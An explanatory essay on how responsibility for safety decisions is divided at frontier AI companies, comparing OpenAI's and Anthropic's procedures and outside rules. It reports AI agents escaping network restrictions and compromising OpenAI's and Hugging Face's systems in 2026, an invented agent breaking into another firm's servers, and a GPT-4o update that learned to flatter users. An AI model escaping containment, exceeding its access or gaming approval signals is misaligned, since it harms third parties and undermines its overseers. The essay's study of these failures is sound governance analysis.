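# Who is responsible for safety decisions inside AI companies

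## What is a safety decision, and what does it mean to be responsible for one?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several times in the life of each model, people at the company have to judge whether it is safe enough to train, make available to staff, release or keep on the market. Each of these choices, made in view of possible harm, is a safety decision. Deciding whether to tell outsiders about a danger is also a safety decision.

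One person rarely makes such a decision alone. Some staff test the model, others summarize the results, a committee may advise, and an executive signs off. The large companies publish rules about who does what, but these rules don't settle what it means to call one of these people responsible. The word has at least five meanings, and when several people share the work, different meanings can apply to different people.

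### When the decisions fall

The first safety decision about a model is to start a training run, which means committing computing power and choosing the tasks and simulated environments in which the model will learn. The next is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The company may then release the model, though this decision is seldom a simple yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options, and notes that some rules, including the European Commission's, require a company to give its reasons for going ahead. After release, the company can still restrict, pause or withdraw the model.

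If something goes wrong at any of these points, someone also has to decide whether to disclose it. Some laws now limit that choice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and that New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours.

Much of the deciding about a model happens before its release, the step that gets most of the public attention. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Its examples of earlier ones are routine: which training environments to filter, which evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do) to run, and which incidents to class as minor. Any of these can make the final decision close to inevitable.

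### Why internal use counts

Kwon and Casper give several reasons to think a model could hurt people before any customer has used it. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request. An internal system may also have access that customers don't get, such as the ability to write to the company's code or launch new training runs. And outsiders see very little of it, because there are no user reports, press coverage or independent researchers testing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want companies to make up for this by disclosing what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs them.

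The worry was borne out in 2026, when training and testing harmed a third party with no release involved. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the incident, drawing on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Whoever saw that traffic and let the runs continue was making a safety decision, whether or not they thought of it as one at the time.

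Legal coverage of internal use is patchy. On Kwon and Casper's reading, as of January 2026, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both explicitly address it but leave key trigger words such as "extensively" undefined, while a bill then before the US Congress provided for enforcement only once a system goes to outside users. Stix and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

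### Five things "responsible" can mean

In an invented case, a company wants its engineers to start using a new model as a coding agent. An evaluator finds that in 3 of 40 test runs the model tried to reach the open internet from a closed environment, and she reports this in full. Her manager, who is new, has a form with one line per test and enters "minor network anomalies". An advisory committee recommends approval. The committee's chair has the full report in his folder and remembers a similar result that later turned serious, but the meeting is running late and he never opens the report. An executive signs the approval. Two weeks later the agent breaks into another firm's servers.

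The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts his list to AI systems. With small changes, we can use it to say who was responsible in this case, and in which sense.

**Having the task.** Everyone in the story has a job to do, but finding this hazard was the evaluator's job, and she did it. Porter and colleagues call having such a task role-responsibility and propose criteria for assigning it fairly. The task should be clear, suited to the context and achievable with the support available, and it should not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer who has to deliver on time and also make sure the product is safe.

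A person can be responsible in the sense of **having caused the outcome**, and the manager is the plainest example. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, and the other conditions would not have been enough without it. If the committee would have held the model back had the form said "3 of 40", the manager's three words count as a cause. The chair's neglect and the executive's signature also count, because the test identifies causes without ranking them.

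**Owing an explanation.** The board will summon the executive because she signed. She may have acted sensibly given the page in front of her, but she still has to account for her decision. In writing on organisations, accountability usually means this duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Some philosophers, including Porter and colleagues, use the word to mean deserving blame. The consequences matter because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a written record of who decided what provides only answerability, and naming someone in it is merely symbolic if the record can't change anything.

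Porter and colleagues hold that a person **deserves blame** for an outcome only if they caused it, could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The chair meets all of these conditions, but the manager probably doesn't, because he filled in the form he was given and had no way of knowing what the anomaly might lead to.

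**Legal liability.** The firm whose servers the agent broke into will most likely sue the company, which the law treats as a person. Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for civil wrongs its employees commit. To win a negligence claim, the injured firm would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers.

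The five senses of responsibility can therefore apply to different parties, such as an evaluator, a manager, an executive, a committee chair and a corporation. They can also apply to one person. *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* retells Hart's example of a drunken sea captain who lost his ship and was responsible in several senses. Such cases are rare in large organisations.

### The problem of many hands

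The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The argument also applies to organisations other than governments, and his later work extends it to oil companies and banks.

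Thompson rejects two easy answers. One is to blame whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of unofficial student notes, traces this view to the sociologist Max Weber. Superiors have only imperfect control over their subordinates, so this approach often blames people for things they could not have prevented. Thompson (2014) remarks in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that, at least in politics, a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for anyone else responsible often stops there.

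The other way to avoid holding individuals responsible is to blame the organisation as a whole. Then either all its members are equally guilty or all have an excuse, and the person who objected to a plan is treated the same as the person who pushed it through. Thompson accepts fining companies but objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, partly because it is unfair and partly because people have less reason to take care when nobody will examine their own conduct. One of his examples is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately declined to judge individuals. The commission complained in its report that "information was not shared", but readers could not tell from this who had failed to share it or which office to redesign to prevent a repeat.

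His own proposal keeps the ordinary criteria for individual responsibility and applies them more strictly to the excuses. In the version he gives in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it, and insofar as they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Most of the work lies in what he refuses to accept:

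- *"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have."* This is often true in organisations, where people are replaceable. But if it excuses one person it excuses each replacement in turn, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present.
- *"I didn't know."* This fails if the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that she should have known mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.
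- *"I had no choice."* Usually this means that all the options were unpleasant. The remedy is to say which options were realistically open and to judge the choice among those.

Another excuse, "it's not my job", is relevant to anyone on an advisory safety committee. According to Wikisum, Thompson allows that advisers who did not make the final decision may sometimes escape responsibility, depending on how much influence their advice had. A committee whose recommendations the executive nearly always follows would have trouble using this excuse.

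Describing the outcome narrowly also helps identify who is responsible. There may be no one person who caused an oil spill, even though a few identifiable people skipped the usual precautions on the well. In the invented case, it is more useful to ask who approved the model without reading the test report than who caused the break-in.

Thompson concedes that even with this approach, the total blame individuals deserve after a disaster can still look small beside the damage. To address the remainder, he proposes giving particular people the job of watching the organisation's structure and changing it, or recommending changes, so that after the next failure it is clear who neglected what. These people need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which is a hard combination because the best information comes from friendly colleagues inside.

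Philosophers disagree about how deep the problem goes. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define it more strictly, as a case where the collective is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*). In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply to Thompson and others that such shortfalls in responsibility are declared too quickly, mainly because of faulty method. For safety decisions, the fairly modest practical implication is that an investigator should examine each individual's responsibility before reporting that no individual was responsible.

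### What delegation hands over

Organisations divide work among many people by delegating, which means giving someone a task along with the authority to carry it out. Everyone agrees that the task and the authority transfer, but there is disagreement about whether moral responsibility does too.

In The American Spectator's *Sorry, You Can't Delegate Responsibility*, a former officer repeats a naval maxim that delegating a task does not transfer responsibility for it. The captain can let a junior officer steer, but the ship is still the captain's responsibility, whatever happens. This seems right about who owes the explanation. If the maxim is also about blame, it repeats the hierarchical answer that the person in charge is at fault, and it is hard to see what a captain who chose a competent officer and left sound orders has done wrong.

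After outside researchers discovered that Volkswagen's cars contained a "defeat device" for cheating emissions tests, the head of its American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible, not he or the company. According to EUROPP's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021), a *New York Times* investigation later revealed that the engineers had sought approval from top management from the beginning.

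Both positions treat responsibility as a fixed quantity that one person loses when another gains it. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* denies this with the example of two independent assassins who shoot the same mayor. Either bullet would have killed her, and each assassin is fully responsible. The article adds that people nonetheless tend to blame one culprit somewhat less once they have found another. This tendency is one reason experimenters have taken an interest in delegation. But the example seems to show that, in principle, one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. On Thompson's criteria, delegating adds a second responsible person, and it reduces the first person's responsibility only to the extent that it actually removes knowledge or control. However, an executive who arranges to see nothing longer than a one-page summary is choosing to know less.

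There is still a practical argument for concentrating responsibility. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024) presents an economic model of teams in which everyone free-rides on the group's reputation when all are jointly responsible. Declaring one member responsible can fix this, but only if the others are safe from sanctions. That condition is hard to reconcile with Thompson's view that each contributor should answer for their own part. A company that puts a single name on each safety decision therefore has to choose between protecting the other contributors and holding them responsible, or find some compromise.

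Delegating to an AI system is a special case because the system can take on the task but not responsibility for it. Porter and colleagues argue that such systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. So if a company lets a model grade another model's safety tests, any blame for a bad grade must fall on people, and it may well fall on the wrong ones. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a whole system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Investigators documented engineering failures, but prosecutors did not charge the Uber unit that ran the programme, and only the safety driver, who had been negligent, was held criminally liable. In an AI company, the person in that position might be the engineer on call when an agent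 escapes the company's control.

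## Who formally decides whether a frontier model is trained, used or released?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with one other member of staff. At both companies, some people test the model, others comment on the results, and the board can step in or is at least told what happened. Each company writes its own rules for this process in a safety framework, a published policy that covers which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they require and who decides. Both companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

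### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A "High" model would significantly add to existing ways of causing severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model would create a new way of causing such harm. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

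A decision to release a model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a "deep dive" first, such as attacks on the model by human experts or a laboratory study.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains.
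4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.
5. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, decides. This includes deciding to accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

The SAG has less power than its place in this sequence suggests. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". If the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate, it is supposed to propose fixes that disrupt the launch as little as possible.

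The SAG has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases. This decision matters because a model outside the framework skips all six steps.

Changes to the framework follow the same process as releases. The SAG reviews them and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. So whoever applies the rules to a model can also change them, subject to any action by the board.

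The framework covers training in much less detail, and nobody has to approve the start of an ordinary training run. It applies to a model still in training only if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. In that case, the company picks a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model) to assess. The framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only in-house, if they substantially advance what its systems can do.

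A newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its section "Allocation of responsibility for risk management" makes one company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks "for EU purposes". The section refers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that sets out the steps above to explain who decides on a release. Of the five senses of responsibility, the new document settles who is legally liable and adds little about who has the task or who owes an explanation.

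The document is more specific about how it can be changed. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose changes. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

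The *Preparedness Framework* described here dates from April 2025 and may soon change. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was going to revise its rules.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure centres on a periodic Risk Report rather than on individual launches. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes this report every three to six months. It covers every model the company has released, plus any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. In-house experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from some outsiders. The draft and the criticism then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy.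 These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development and release plans that depend on it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from the shareholders.

If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model in the three to six months between Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. If it starts using a significantly riskier model internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising this. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable.

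Between reports, the main check inside the company is the RSO, who has to approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models. The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports of violations, and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The same person therefore approves a decision, interprets the rule that governs it and may receive the complaint about it. Anthropic has reduced this overlap somewhat by letting staff take complaints to other people, including a board member when the complaint is about the RSO.

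The CEO and RSO can't decide alone in one case. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk on the world, but want to go ahead partly because its rivals' models pose those risks anyway. If this argument, which it calls "marginal risk analysis", plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

That seems like the right place for an extra signature, since every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and all of them can end up releasing models that none would defend on its own merits. The phrase "major role" is the weak point, because Anthropic hasn't named anyone to decide when the condition applies. The judgement presumably falls to the RSO, who interprets the policy. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without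 comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival, but the same executive would still decide.

### What the trust can do

The LTBT has little power over any particular model. Anthropic regularly briefs it, and since April 2026 it has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the proposed reviewers. Its main power is over the board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. It cannot dismiss the CEO directly. To stop a release they thought reckless, the trustees would have to work through the directors, replacing them if necessary, which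 would be slow.

The founders also have considerable power. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the seven co-founders, who include the CEO, Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

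### From a rule to a judgement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) now leaves more to be decided, so who decides matters more than it used to. Under the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Someone still had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, but the policy specified what to do if they weren't.

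Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a significant lead with a model that can greatly speed up AI research, or if all its relevant competitors already have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases it may still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and those who stopped will lose the ability to do safety research.

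In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that since Anthropic can change the policy at any time, "the central principle is trust". He calls it a plan of action, not a set of commitments. This is a little too dismissive of the procedural parts, since he himself lists the Risk Reports and the points at which the CEO, board or trust could refuse among the promises that matter most. But he is right about the substance, because very little in the policy obliges the CEO and RSO to respond in a particular way if a Risk Report describes a serious danger.

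Anthropic has a procedural safeguard that OpenAI's framework lacks. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who apply the policy, can propose changes to it, but only the board can approve them, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Outsiders who check the work

Anthropic wants independent organisations to read its unredacted Risk Reports and publish their opinions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. For now the company describes these reviews as an experiment, but a review is required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) requests one, though that review may stay private. A review is also required if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside reader couldn't judge the conclusions.

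In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published one such review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the report Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the public report gave the acceleration as less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

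So the public learned from the review how close the call was, which it could not have learned from the report itself. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. The timing is a more serious limitation. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the LTBT, after the CEO and RSO have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. METR's opinion came out roughly three months after the report.

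Five days later, Zinner reports, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. It is unclear whether the prospectus announcement makes external review compulsory. Unless the LTBT asks for a review, one is required only if a *model* crosses the threshold, and Anthropic doesn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have done so. This is also a question of interpretation, so it falls to the RSO.

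Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. This review deliberately does not assess whether the decisions were good, but it can still find procedural mistakes. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The delay hardly matters, but the omissions might have, because a test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability makes the model look safer than it is, and everyone higher up relies on the result.

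### The two procedures side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Company staff, and outside evaluators for some models | Company experts, and outside evaluators where Anthropic thinks it appropriate |
| **Who recommends** | The SAG | No standing committee; experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it |
| **Who decides** | The CEO or a person the CEO designates | The CEO and the RSO; the board and LTBT must also approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
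| **Who can overrule** | The board | The policy gives no one an express power to reverse a decision; the board has its ordinary authority over management, and the LTBT can replace most directors |
| **Who learns of it afterwards** | The SSC, through its oversight; staff who ask for a summary; the public, for major releases | The board and the LTBT; at least 200 staff in full and most others with light redactions; the public, with more redactions |

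### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that the other three companies published in 2025 are vaguer about who decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 allows general release of a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds only after an appropriate corporate governance function has found the safety case adequate. The February version gave examples of such bodies, including the AGI Safety Council. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also of February 2025, a leadership team reviews the evidence, then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Neither company's framework identifies the person accountable for a bad decision.

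xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 included a plan to name "risk owners" for areas such as weapons and loss of control. The company's founder, Elon Musk, has reportedly taken the view that safety is everyone's job and not a department's. There is something to this. A safety department can turn into a place where product engineers send their worries and then forget about them, and it may have no power over what ships. But when everyone has the task, it is hard to show afterwards that any particular person neglected it, which is the problem of many hands again. Thompson's remedy was to give certain people the specific job of watching how the organisation works. Nothing stops a company from doing that and also expecting care from everyone else.

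### Does anyone who does the testing hold a veto?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a veto to the people who test models. The evaluator in the invented case, who saw a model try to reach the internet in 3 of 40 runs, could not stop the release at either company. At OpenAI, she would contribute to a report for a committee that the CEO can bypass. At Anthropic, the RSO comes closest to having a veto, because the policy requires the RSO and the CEO to decide together. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. If both must approve a release, either can block it, but this depends on how free the RSO feels to refuse the CEO.

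Testers can influence what the decision-makers know, though how much depends largely on each company's reporting procedures. Anthropic sends the internal feedback to the CEO and RSO along with the report, and then to the board and the LTBT, so an evaluator's written objection may reach them even if a manager would have dismissed it as a minor anomaly. At least 200 employees can also compare the full report with the public one. OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. A summary is less useful than a full report to an employee who suspects that something important has been left out.

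AI systems have also begun to take part in this work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, the danger that models like Claude will pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Claude may well notice errors that people missed, but it can't be held responsible for the assessment, and it is an odd choice of independent reviewer because the assessment concerns models like itself.

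### What outside rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding about people. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Commitment 8 of that chapter requires a signatory to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

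- **Oversight** of how the company manages these risks, which goes to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks, which goes to senior executives, who can pass parts of it to operational managers.
- **Support and monitoring**, which goes to at least one senior executive who is not also in charge of the activities that produce the risk, such as research or product development.
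- **Assurance** that the whole arrangement works, which goes to someone like a head of internal audit.

The monitoring requirement separates the person who watches a risk from the person who profits from taking it. Banks have long had a similar separation. But the Code doesn't give the executive who monitors risk a veto, and the final decision can stay with the CEO. In the public summary of its arrangements, OpenAI gives oversight to the Irish company's board but doesn't identify who holds the other three responsibilities.

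California's SB 53 relies instead on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the framework, the developer must describe its internal governance practices and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The law lets the company choose who decides, so a developer could comply by disclosing that its CEO decides everything, as long as that was true and the rest of the framework met the law's requirements.

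It also matters which document a company puts its promises in. Anthropic says it meets SB 53's requirements through compliance frameworks separate from the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this separate framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the state can hold Anthropic to the weaker document, while the promises about internal models depend mainly on the company keeping its word. OpenAI also has two documents, and the one for legal compliance covers internal use only "in some cases", which involve models evading oversight.

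The newest and loosest arrangement is a White House accord that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the signatories are to police themselves. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety, so the auditor may be the bigger change for them, depending on what it is allowed to see and whether it reports its findings before or after a release.

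### Should the chief executive have the last word?

The usual argument for letting one executive decide is that somebody has to be answerable. If a committee votes to release a model that then does damage, each member who voted for it can blame the others, but an executive who decided alone can't. The executive also controls the money and the staff, and so can delay a launch and assign more engineers to the safeguards, as well as refuse a release. One person can also act quickly. The clause that stops OpenAI's SAG from blocking a release by stalling also lets the CEO halt one without waiting for the SAG to meet.

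Another argument is that only the person at the top sees everything, including the test results, the state of the company's security, the contracts and what rivals are about to do. This was always a bit optimistic, because leaders often rely on short summaries written by others, and the argument is getting weaker as AI systems do more of the research. In its prospectus, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where any individual or group of humans might struggle to understand and control them. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that it has in the past noticed a significant acceleration in its development only after it had happened.

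The argument against letting executives decide is that the CEO's job is to make the company succeed. A delay hurts the company immediately, while the harm from a premature release is uncertain and would mostly fall on other people. A chief executive can be sincere about safety and still find, launch after launch, that the evidence looks good enough. The sums involved make caution harder. The Standard puts Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic does tell investors its public mission could lead it to delay or give up opportunities at their expense. This protects the company from some shareholder complaints if it chooses caution, but doesn't require it to do so.

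The people best placed to correct an executive's judgement also tend to depend on that executive. OpenAI's leadership, for example, picks the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). An independent director or trustee depends less on the CEO but usually knows less, and hears about most decisions after they are made.

A company could let the executive keep the power to stop a model but require a second, independent person to agree before it goes ahead. The executive would remain answerable, and the extra approval could only make the company more cautious. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks a delay does. If stopping is nearly always the safe choice, more people should be able to stop a release, including some of those who ran the tests. Anthropic's leaders reject that premise, arguing that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe.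 They could be right, but they also have an interest in the argument, because they would have to give up some of their discretion. The company partly acknowledges this problem in its policy, which sends decisions that depend on rivals' behaviour to the board and the LTBT.

Even there, external review may come too late to help, because the board and the trust can currently give their approval before the reviewer has written anything. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing the review before they consider a report, and may later require this.

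## What happens to these procedures when a launch is due?

OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Its first big chance to use the framework came the following spring, when its leaders had already chosen a launch date. Leaks, press reports and the companies' own publications show roughly who knew what, who decided, and on what grounds, for that launch and five later decisions. Two of the later decisions were also about model releases. The other three were about the rules Meta wrote for its chatbots, whether OpenAI should warn the police about a user, and whether OpenAI should pause a training run.

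### GPT-4o, May 2024: a week for the tests

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal, the company invited staff to a launch party before anyone had begun testing the model for catastrophic risks. Many employees expected the model to pass, but they also knew the testers would have very little time.

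A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that he had raised the problem in April with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The testing took one week, despite complaints from employees.

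The leaders who had set the date went ahead with the launch. Their formal basis for doing so would have been the model's risk scores. Under the rule in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company can deploy a model only if it rates the remaining risk "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI published the card in August, about three months after the launch, so outsiders could not check the scores against the decision at the time.

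Afterwards, people at OpenAI disagreed about what had happened. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but admitted that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. The preparedness representative thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again."

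The fallback plan was a good idea. It made the new version much easier to reject, because the company would still have had something to launch. But the plan also committed the company to releasing some version of GPT-4o on the day, and only an alarming test result within a week could change which one. An ambiguous result that needed another two weeks of work would have been hard to act on. Other launches may have faced the same time pressure. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February, before the testing began, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

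There is no evidence that the short week let a dangerous model through. But the case shows that a company can complete every step of its procedure and still leave the people carrying it out feeling that the result was decided in advance.

### GPT-4o, April 2025: good scores and an odd feeling

A year later OpenAI updated the same model and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew the update within days. Its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about what people had noticed before the launch.

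Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the expert testers, experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company's pre-deployment checks did not include a test for it.

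Whoever made the decision knew about both the scores and the testers' doubts. OpenAI describes having to choose whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and says it launched because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account, which is natural in a company apology but doesn't show whether an executive, a product manager or a group made the decision.

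The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win it. The update added a new reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Those ratings are also among the things it measures in an A/B test, and it took users' approval as a reason to release the model. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on that test. The expert testers were one of the few checks that did not depend on whether ordinary users were pleased.

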